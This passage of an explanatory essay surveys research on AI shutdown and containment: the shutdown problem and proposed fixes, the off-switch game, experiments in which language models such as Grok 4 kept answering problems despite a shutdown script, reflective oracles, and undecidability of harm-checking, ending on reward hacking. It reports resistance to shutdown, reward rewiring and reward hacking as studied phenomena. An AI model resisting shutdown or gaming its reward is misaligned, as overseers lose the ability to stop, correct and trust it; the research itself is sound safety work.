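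According to a summary of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, agents trained with DReST scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The team also trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Before training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with an average probability of 0.42. Training cut Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

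These results are encouraging for a first attempt, since the models had not trained on that setting. But the models still paid at least about a quarter of the time, whereas an agent that compared its options length by length would never pay.

### What neutrality costs

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks neutrality sacrifices too much. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares a POST agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. He overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent likewise does its best at each run length but ignores its power to get a longer run in which it could do much more.

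Suppose a short run on the grid offers one coin and a long run offers nine. A conventional agent chooses the long run and collects nine. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages five. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because each collects every coin available at the length it chose. The 11% and 18% gains therefore don't answer Thorstad's objection. He points out that the loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins, although with two lengths it never exceeds half of the long run's coins.

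Cullen and colleagues accept part of this. As Thorstad acknowledges, they say their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins would capture better. They could add that the agent could get most of the lost coins only by delaying its own shutdown, and the design's purpose is to prevent such delays.

This defence works well when an agent would run longer by jamming a button, but less well when it would run longer by taking ordinary care. A delivery robot that is neutral about how long it runs has no reason of its own to recharge its battery or stay out of a river, if these affect only when it stops working. Dropping completeness does remove the obstacle in Thornley's theorems. Designers could then reward such precautions separately, but part of the difficulty would remain, because they would have to say which ways of staying in operation are acceptable.

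### Uncertainty about the goal

The transcription example assumes that the program has no uncertainty about the value of each outcome. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2016 with the *off-switch game*. In the game, a robot and a human share a goal, but only the human knows what it is. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

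Suppose a robot gardener is deciding whether to cut down a pear tree. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would be glad, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance that she would be upset, which is worth −10. Cutting the tree down now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner lets it continue when she wants the tree gone and switches it off when she doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot has no incentive to disable its off switch.

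Whether the robot waits depends on its own uncertainty and on her judgment. If she chose wrongly 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting at once. If she were any less reliable, the robot would act without her. If the robot were certain the job was worth 2, it would act without her even if she made mistakes only 10% of the time, because waiting would be worth 1.8.

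This doesn't contradict Thornley's theorems, because he assumes that interfering with the button changes only the chance of a press. In the garden, interfering also changes what the robot can learn when the owner doesn't use the switch. If the switch works, the robot learns that she wants the tree gone, but if the robot has disabled it, the robot learns nothing. The robot obeys when she does use the switch because that gives it useful information.

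That is also the proposal's weak point, as Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, because it relies on the designers having correctly specified what the robot thinks people might want. Suppose they left out the possibility that anyone is fond of pear trees. The robot is then sure that the owner will be glad, and when she reaches for the switch, it concludes that she is making a mistake. But people would need the switch precisely when the designers have made this kind of error. Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) adds that an agent may not value new information in the way the game assumes, and that even an agent that does may fail to learn what people actually prefer.

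In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) found another way for the robot to misjudge its owner. In their version of the game, the robot learns from her choices between pairs of options. She may be unable to rank a shady tree against a sunny vegetable bed. If the robot makes her choose anyway, she may pick the tree on Monday and the vegetables on Tuesday. She has made no mistake, but she looks unreliable to the robot. They prove that a robot that sees her this way and is certain of its own estimates will always avoid her supervision.

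If the owner can answer that she can't compare the two options, the problem disappears, and if she is rational, waiting is never worse than acting alone. Benavoli and colleagues point out that language model developers commonly train on forced choices, which don't allow that answer. Here the human's preferences are incomplete, whereas Thornley wants the agent's to be. The two proposals are compatible, but evidence for one does not support the other.

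### One reward or several

Another possible culprit is the practice of expressing everything an agent should care about as a single number. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward, added up over time with later rewards counting for less, can meet all five of the 2015 desiderata in every environment with these features:

- a shutdown action, after which the agent earns 0 forever
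- a rewiring action, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward
- catastrophic states, which people would hate but for which the agent earns a positive reward

The proof shows how each feature can make an agent misbehave. The agent resists shutdown whenever it expects a total reward above 0 from continuing. Suppose genuine rewards never exceed 1 per step, rewiring gives a reward of 3 per step, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Honest work is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but rewiring is worth 30. Finally, if a large reward lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent will pass through that state to reach it.

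This tells us less about rewards in general than it seems to, because the environment already contains the temptations. For example, rewiring looks attractive only because the model assigns the replacement reward the same value as the real one. An agent that judged the future by its present goals would see no benefit in rewiring.

Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate rewards, in order of importance. The first is +1 if the agent waits for human approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The next three are for keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and the last is for doing the task.

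Nayebi calls this ordering lexicographic, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match, but strictly the agent maximizes a weighted sum. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the penalty for irreversible effects is all or nothing, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions for a single decision. Waiting instead of acting then adds 86 to the total, while the task can change it by at most 20. No gain from the task would make up for failing to wait, even if the agent also lied or caused irreversible effects to get it.

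Nayebi proves his guarantee for an agent that still has a single scalar reward. The agent behaves well because it is rewarded for obedience and because no action in his off-switch game replaces the reward. It also has to ask permission for everything it does, which could make it slow to work with.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions in a row, since a small breach now might bring large rewards later. Nayebi shows that suitable weights are enough only if each step counts for less than a third as much as the one before, and sometimes the limit is lower. At a third, a reward three steps away is worth 1/27 of the same reward now. For more patient agents, he also has to cap the rewards. This looks very much like the trade-off in Thornley's theorem about patience, although their models differ.

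Benavoli and colleagues use a true dictionary ordering. They begin with a robot that gets a fixed bonus for following its owner's shutdown instructions. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, the robot will give up one task to obey, but not eleven. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make it disobey. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the robot could no longer tell a good job from a bad one. In a dictionary ordering, the robot compares its options by obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of lower-ranked gains adds up to a higher-ranked one.

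Benavoli and colleagues conclude that this solves the shutdown problem, but their model treats the owner's instruction as a fixed input. They show that the robot won't ignore an instruction, but they don't address whether it would talk her out of giving one, which is an important part of the problem. Strict priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain, as in their example of a robot that refuses to drive out for coffee because any drive carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a human pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. But a robot that gives shutdown strict priority would still abandon any amount of work to lower its chance of missing an instruction by even one in a billion.

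Thornley's theorems don't apply to the robot because the value it places on shutting down depends on whether its owner has asked it to. The dictionary ordering is not the reason, since none of Thornley's conditions rules out such an ordering, and a robot that has one can have complete and transitive preferences.

### What an agent prefers once someone has asked

Thorstad's criticism centres on this dependence. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it if left alone, but he prefers to drop it once Thorstad has asked him to. Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem describes only what an agent prefers when left alone, although the shutdown problem concerns agents that someone has asked to stop.

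He therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may request a shutdown. A request changes what the agent believes, much as in the off-switch game. If people urgently want it to stop, carrying on is probably more dangerous than it thought. A request also changes what it means to interfere with the button. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent to interfering when nobody has said anything but not when someone has just told it to stop, which violates the condition that the agent doesn't care about interference in itself.

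Thornley had considered training agents to violate this condition and decided that it couldn't provide enough assurance. His first worry resembles the one Soares and colleagues had about penalties: the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training, and still set up a decoy button or build a copy of itself that ignores the real button. Even a general aversion to interference might be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity, and a patient agent will give up a lot to find one.

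Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise ignore emphatic requests to stop. It is hard to build an agent that always does what we want, he argues, but much more has to go wrong before an agent causes a catastrophe after someone has begged it not to.

Thorstad and Thornley disagree partly because they have different aims. Thorstad is examining the shutdown problem as part of an argument that AI could destroy humanity, and he is right that the theorems can't support that conclusion without further assumptions about what agents believe and care about. Thornley wants designers to be confident that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, which requires more than showing that many agents would probably comply.

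Thorstad's extra step also leaves a gap. In his model, the request comes before the agent can do anything about it, but a capable agent could anticipate it. Thorstad himself requires that an agent not try to prevent requests, but an agent that would comply with a request might still stop people from making one.

He also criticizes a formal result from 2023 by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent learns to act perfectly in every situation it meets in training, and that all the reward functions consistent with this are equally likely. In a new situation, any reward function that favours shutting down can be changed by swapping the value of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new reward function favours staying on. The two functions are equally likely, so when there are many such states, the agent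 is very unlikely to shut down.

The proof assumes that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it hasn't met. Thorstad objects that you have probably never had to decide whether to steal an unattended albino snake, but you know not to, because you have learned about theft in general. He argues that current AI systems also generalize from experience. This objection seems strong, and we can check the assumption against real systems.

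### Language models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published the best-known experiments on shutdown resistance in 2026, and Thorstad describes them in some detail. The researchers gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

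The models had instructions to finish the problems, so it may not be surprising that they tried. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they made clear that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when they said it took priority over every other instruction.

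Benavoli and colleagues also report that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain if the models were simply following the most authoritative instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were still ambiguous. When they told three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, though a wish to survive should, if anything, have made them resist more. According to the references in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post dates from July 2025 and the first version of Schlatter and colleagues'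 paper from September, so the post can't have been a reply to the paper itself.

Thorstad concludes that these experiments are weak evidence of a general problem. The task was harmless, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a plain instruction came from one model. That conclusion seems fair, but it is still worrying that a developer had to find the right wording before Grok 4 would stop.

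None of this confirms Thornley's theorems. A model might avoid the script because it misread its instructions, without having the stable preferences the theorems describe. Perfect obedience wouldn't refute the theorems either, because they apply only to agents that meet their conditions. Thornley's own example of an agent that can be safely shut down is MuZero, a game-playing program that doesn't know it has an off switch and couldn't affect it. A language model that lets the script run may do so because it cares about the request, because it has no preference about how long it runs, or because it hasn't noticed a way round the script. Making the model more capable would be enough to change the result only in the last case.

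## The grain of truth problem: predicting opponents as capable as oneself

The robot gardener could predict its owner because her decision about the pear tree didn't depend on what she expected the robot to do. When two agents deal with each other as equals, each one's best action depends on a prediction of the other, and the other agent is making the same kind of prediction. Game theorists struggled with this problem in the 1990s, well before alignment researchers took it up.

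Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies every morning. Each puts down a penny, heads or tails up. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, and the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to toss their coins. But if Ben has played heads on most mornings, Ann has a good reason to play heads too, so it isn't obvious that two people who learn from experience would ever reach the equilibrium.

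Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave a condition under which players learn to predict each other. Each player starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each strategy the other might be using. Players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the game goes on, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. If each prior gives some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, both players eventually predict each other accurately and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. This probability is called the *grain of truth*.

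The condition is hard to meet because Ann and Ben each play a best response to their own prior, and each prior has to include the other player's strategy. If both priors cover the same set of strategies, that set must contain the best responses to priors over it. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a reasonably large set with this property.

### Why computable strategies are not enough

Some small sets of strategies include the best response to an opponent drawn from the same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. The set contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the version that has no round limit.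 Someone who expects an opponent from this set does best by cooperating until a defection seems close and then defecting forever, which is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer always in the set.

A larger candidate is the set of all computable strategies, meaning those a computer program can carry out. Suppose Ben's prior gives some probability to each of these strategies and his best response is also computable. Then Ann can use a program that runs Ben's program every morning to find out which side he is about to play, and plays the same side. Her strategy is computable, so Ben's prior includes it, and he learns to predict her moves almost perfectly. He should then play the opposite side and win, but Ann's program matches him every time, so he always loses. Ben's best response therefore can't be computable.

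Tossing a coin doesn't help Ben. Ann's program can estimate how likely he is to play heads and choose the side he favours. Her moves are still predictable, so once Ben learns to predict them, his only best response is to play the opposite side with certainty, and then she matches him again.

Giving both players a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given ordinary program will ever finish, doesn't solve the problem either. As *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains, a program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict other programs that have one. This resembles the tower of theories, in which each theory could justify trust only in those below it.

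### Two negative results

The problem also has sources other than computability. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe the other is choosing heads or tails by tossing a biased coin, and try to learn the bias. Unless a player's current estimate makes heads and tails exactly equally good, that player will choose one side for certain. So neither is tossing a coin, and the bias each is trying to learn doesn't exist. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved a general result of this kind for many repeated games. If the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain technical sense, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur.

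*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) changes the prizes in matching pennies to an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose that after ten rounds Ben thinks there is a 12.7% chance that Ann will play heads. He is willing to toss a coin only if this makes heads and tails equally attractive to him. If his tastes could be any numbers in a continuous range, the probability of this is zero, so he plays one side for certain. Ann does the same. But if both players choose for certain, they can't both have predicted correctly, because the loser would have played the other side.

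This version assumes that the players care only about today's prize. Foster and Young then prove that for a class of such games, even when players plan ahead, some player almost surely never learns to predict the opponent, whatever the players' priors and learning rules.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a different imaginary device, the *reflective oracle*. You give it a program *M* and a number *p*, and it answers the question "Does *M* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program may toss coins, and it may consult the same oracle. The rules are:

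- If the probability is greater than *p*, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

The last rule matters for a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were greater than ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make 1 − *q* equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − *q* were less than ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make 1 − *q* equal to 1, also a contradiction. So *q* must be ½, and since the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the last rule allows the oracle to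 answer at random. Christiano had already helped to avoid the liar paradox in a similar way, with a reasoner that never knows its own probabilities exactly.

Every answer can affect the behaviour of many other programs, so we still need to know that consistent answers exist for all questions at once. We can think of an oracle as an infinite table that lists the probability that it answers yes to each question. Any table determines how programs would behave if they consulted it, and this behaviour determines which tables are correct. A reflective oracle is a table that is correct about the programs that consult it.

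For the contrary program, we can graph the correct probability of a yes against *q*. It is 1 when *q* is below ½ and 0 when *q* is above ½. We need a point where the correct probability equals *q*, so the graph has to meet the diagonal. If ties had a fixed answer, the graph would jump over the diagonal at ½. Since any probability is allowed at a tie, a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal at *q* = ½.

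Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing of this kind in many dimensions, and Fallenstein and colleagues use a version for infinitely many. Roughly, the theorem requires that for any table there is at least one correct table, that any blend of two correct tables is also correct, and that the graph has no gaps. Allowing every probability at a tie closes the gaps.

### Matching pennies again

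Now let Ann and Ben be programs that know each other's code and share a reflective oracle. Each of them asks about a small auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability:

> (value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

This is greater than ½ exactly when heads is the better choice. Ann asks whether it is greater than ½ and plays heads if the answer is yes. Ben does the same with his own values.

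Suppose Ann plays heads with probability *a* and Ben with probability *b*. Heads is worth *b* to Ann and tails 1 − *b*, so her formula gives (*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1)/2 = *b*. Heads is worth 1 − *a* to Ben and tails *a*, so his formula gives 1 − *a*. If *b* were greater than ½, Ann would always play heads. Ben's formula would then give 0, so he would always play tails and *b* would be 0. If *b* were less than ½, Ann would always play tails and Ben would always play heads, so *b* would be 1. So *b* must be ½, and similar reasoning shows that *a* is ½.

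The two programs play the equilibrium although neither was written to randomize. They also avoid the endless loop that would result if each ran the other's code. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind reach a Nash equilibrium in any one-off game, and that for every equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to it.

Leike and colleagues extended the idea to players who don't know each other's strategies. They fix one reflective oracle and take the set of all strategies that a program can compute with its help, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. Some programs run forever without producing a move, and nobody can identify them all in advance. The oracle assigns their missing probability to one move or another, so every program defines a complete strategy and a prior over the set can be used for prediction. The set also contains a best response to any such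 prior, since a player can compare two moves by asking the oracle a single question and can pick either move in a tie. Both players therefore have a grain of truth. Ann can still ask the oracle what Ben is likely to do, but the answer doesn't help her if he chooses by tossing a fair coin.

### What the players learn

A grain of truth leads to equilibrium only under further conditions. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike and colleagues said that convergence in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, concede that it neither stated nor proved this result quite correctly, and supply the proof. The result holds if the payoffs are computable, each player knows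 their own payoffs, everyone sees all past moves, and each player's prior covers the whole set. With probability one, the players eventually behave almost exactly as they would in an approximate equilibrium. For example, if Ann and Ben care little about the future, they end up tossing nearly fair coins. Players don't need to know that their opponent is a Bayesian, although the 2016 paper said they did.

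Bayesian players whose priors contain a grain of truth can still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, while Ben always plays heads. Ben wins only a third of the rounds and could win every round by playing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But each player's prior gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from routine means a reward of 0 forever, so neither ever explores to find out whether this is true.

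Leike and colleagues solve this with *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, the player picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1 in any computable game, even if they don't know at first that they have opponents. They may never learn what would have happened in situations that didn't arise.

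Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracle from two possible moves to any finite number and use it for an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

They also explain that the negative results don't apply because the new set breaks one of Nachbar's conditions. The condition requires every randomized strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the set, that makes only moves the randomized strategy would make with at least some minimum probability. The new set contains a strategy that, on morning *t*, uses the oracle to do the opposite of whatever the *t*-th program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set appears somewhere in the list of programs, so on some morning it makes a move that this strategy would never make.

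Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the new result allows only computable payoffs, and a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being computable. This is correct but odd, since no real player could tell whether Ben's liking for chips is a computable number. Foster and Young's argument depends on an equally fine distinction, because it assumes that Ben will refuse to toss a coin if one side is better by a billionth. Game theorists have since found simple learning rules that aren't fully rational but reach equilibrium in every finite game. Much of Foster and Young's obstacle therefore seems to come from requiring players to maximize perfectly.

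### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues describe a program whose answers approach those of a reflective oracle. At stage *k* it chooses approximate answers to the first *k* questions and checks them against what the programs in those questions do within *k* steps. If the answers can't be extended consistently, it goes back and tries others. Each answer eventually converges, but there is no general way to tell how close it is to its final value.

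This is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to build such a player, but most of it has little to do with opponents. A Bayesian learner like AIXI, whose prior covers every computable world, is uncomputable even when it is alone. Leike and colleagues point out that optimal behaviour can be approached in the limit here, but not in the broader class of worlds usually studied. So the contradiction in matching pennies was an artifact of requiring strategies to be computable in the ordinary sense. It disappears in a formalism where the players are still Bayesians who predict opponents as capable as themselves, and the computational demands are no worse than those that theorists of ideal learners had already accepted.

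A more serious problem is that all the players must use the same oracle, and there are many possible oracles. Suppose two drivers meet in a narrow lane and want to pass safely. One reflective oracle leads both drivers to keep left, and another leads both to keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, each will be sure of having predicted the other correctly, but they will crash.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) obtains a grain of truth from a different oracle, which answers questions about an ideal predictor that is itself part of the world it predicts. This suggests that the solution doesn't depend on the details of one particular oracle, although the agents still have to consult a common one.

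Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It seems harmless when an agent is predicting itself, as in the self-trust theorem for logical inductors. Between strangers, it partly replaces classical game theory's assumption that players would settle on the same equilibrium, so this part of the difficulty has moved into the new assumption. Two AI systems from different developers would have no obvious reason to share an oracle or whatever practical approximation replaces it.

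## Impossibility results that cover every program or every policy

In matching pennies, Ben's best response could not be computable, because Ann could run his program and choose her move accordingly. Alan Turing used a similar trick in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program *H* could do this. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own code. The contrary program runs forever if *H* predicts that the program stops, and stops otherwise. Given its own code, the contrary program therefore stops exactly when *H* predicts that it won't, so *H* is wrong about it.

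The problem *H* was meant to solve is called the *halting problem*. A problem of this kind is *undecidable* if no program answers every case correctly. A single program that *H* gets wrong is enough to refute it, so the proof depends on requiring *H* to be right about every program. Several impossibility results about AI safety depend on a similar requirement, although people who build a system usually need answers about far fewer programs.

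### A test for harm

Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to other *semantic* properties, which depend on what a program does and not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never sends an email" is a semantic property, whereas "has fewer than 1,000 lines" depends only on the program's text, so a computer can check it by counting.

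Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. They imagine a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) that reports whether program *R* will harm people when given input *D*. To show that it can't exist, they use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful.
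3. If *T* stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If *T* runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful part.
4. So Harm, applied to the new program, would reveal whether *T* stops on *I*.

No procedure can determine whether *T* halts on *I* for every *T* and *I*, so no procedure can detect harm in every program. Replacing the harmful act with another behaviour gives Rice's theorem by much the same argument.

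Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, so cutting the power would meet only the first requirement. They also assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has some operation that harms people.

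Their theorem shows that no single test works for all programs, which leaves open whether a test could work for a particular one. Assuming that the machine can simulate any program doesn't settle this. A web browser can run any script, memory permitting, but its designers can still protect your files by giving scripts no command that deletes them. The program in the proof is hard to judge because whether it reaches a harmful command depends on an unpredictable calculation. The same objection applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any "sufficiently expressive" AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Some questions about such a system will be undecidable, but not necessarily the ones that matter for safety.

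Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many marks as possible on a blank tape before stopping. No program can recognize all of them. When they wrote, nobody had proved what about 40 machines with five internal states would do. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes answer every question in a finite part of an undecidable problem, though this one took decades. The six-state case is much harder, since the record holder in 2016 ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

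### Checkers that may decline

A practical checker can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". Steinhardt relied on such checkers when he argued that an AI could avoid Löb's theorem by proposing only changes that are easy to verify.

Suppose a hospital pump must never deliver more than 10 millilitres of a drug per hour. A checker could approve a program if every command to the motor passes through a short routine that reduces any higher rate to 10, and return "don't know" otherwise. As long as the routine works, the checker never approves an unsafe program. It also fails to approve some safe ones, such as a program whose long calculation happens never to produce a rate above 10, but the programmer can add the routine and try again.

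Rice's theorem still implies that such a checker, if it is never wrong, must decline to answer for infinitely many programs. If it declined for only finitely many, someone could add a list of the correct answers for those programs, and the result would decide every case, which the theorem rules out. This limitation matters little if the programs the checker does approve include the ones people want to use.

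Alfonseca and colleagues mention formal verification, the field that produces these checkers, and its use in scheduling trains. They reject it for superintelligence because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas people will want a superintelligence to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that the theorem does not support.

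### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and stress the word "arbitrary". Designers could start with a few components that provably have some safety property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way would have the property, and there is no limit to how many they could build.

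An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed sequence of calculations, so it always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are only 2^*L* possible inputs. Suppose we have a *judge function*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A computer can then run the network on every input and check each output with the judge, so alignment is decidable for this network.

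Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method, which is to run the judge while the system is in use and replace any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. The routine in the pump does this. They concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A rate above 10 is easy to recognize, but a judge for a system that gives legal advice would need a definition of harmful advice.

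Loops can remove the guarantee that a system stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that a language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cap the answer's length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds a second loop, but the judge covers only single answers. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They add that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned.

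Being able to decide whether a system halts does not always let us decide its other properties, though they also claim that it does. Suppose a program takes a whole number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and does harm if *T* has stopped by then. This program halts for every *n*. But to know whether any *n* leads to harm, we would have to know whether *T* ever stops, which is the halting problem. The exhaustive check works on the neural network because the network always halts and its input has a fixed length.

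### From undecidable to infeasible

A 100-bit input is about as long as twelve characters of text. There are 2^100 such inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. An agent that received 100 bits at each of 1,000 steps could see 2^100,000 different sequences.

Melo and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest designing systems that halt within a tractable limit, such as 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 steps would keep a million computers busy for 38 years at a billion steps per second each. The undecidability was an artifact of allowing programs and inputs of unlimited size. Limiting their size removes it, but trying every input can still take too long. Checking the design can take much less work, because an engineer can verify the pump by reading the routine and confirming that every command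 passes through it, however long the input is.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying the safety of capable systems is unavoidably hard. Yao assumes that these systems are flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, that a safe system must cause no catastrophe on any possible input, and that society's tolerance for errors approaches zero as systems become more capable. Under these assumptions, Yao proves that checking for perfect safety is *coNP-complete*. One harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that confirms safety in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables.

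This theorem has the same limitation as the one about harm. It rules out a fast test that works on every system, including those built from the hardest formulas, but it doesn't rule out a checker that may return no answer or a system designed to be easy to check.

Yao says the result still holds if we tolerate a few errors, as long as the tolerance is smaller than the smallest possible non-zero error rate. But a tolerance that small allows no errors. For example, if a system has 100-bit inputs, all equally likely, failing on just one of them gives an error rate of about 8 × 10^−31, and the tolerance would have to be below that.

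Yao wants a tolerance of one in a billion, which supposedly lies within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. This seems backwards, because Yao also estimates that the top of that range shrinks exponentially as systems become more complex. If the top of the range is 2^−*m* for a system of complexity *m*, one in a billion is already above it when *m* is 30. Testing can also establish an error rate that low. If a system handles three billion randomly chosen inputs without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion. At a billion runs per second, the test takes three seconds.

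The test is informative only if its inputs resemble the ones the system will receive in use. Yao replies that a capable system with bad goals may search for the rare inputs that cause trouble, behave well during testing, or create situations that no test included. These are serious reasons to care about worst cases, but they concern what such a system would try to do, and the complexity theorem adds little to them.

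Yao's claims that safe systems are vanishingly rare also depend on strong assumptions. In one theorem, Yao assumes that only one behaviour is safe. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs, so under this assumption only 1 in 16 is safe. If safety only rules out one answer to one combination of inputs, 8 of the 16 are safe. In another theorem, Yao concludes that safe policies have measure zero, so a random choice would practically never find one. But in Yao's own sample of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met the chosen safety threshold. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, although it suggests that policies meeting the threshold are rare but can be found even without training.

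### When a proxy ranks policies correctly

The word "every" is just as important in a well-known theorem about *reward hacking*. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want from an agent, so they train it on a *proxy* reward that they hope is close enough. One boat-racing program's proxy rewarded collecting power-ups, so the program spun in circles collecting them instead of following the course.

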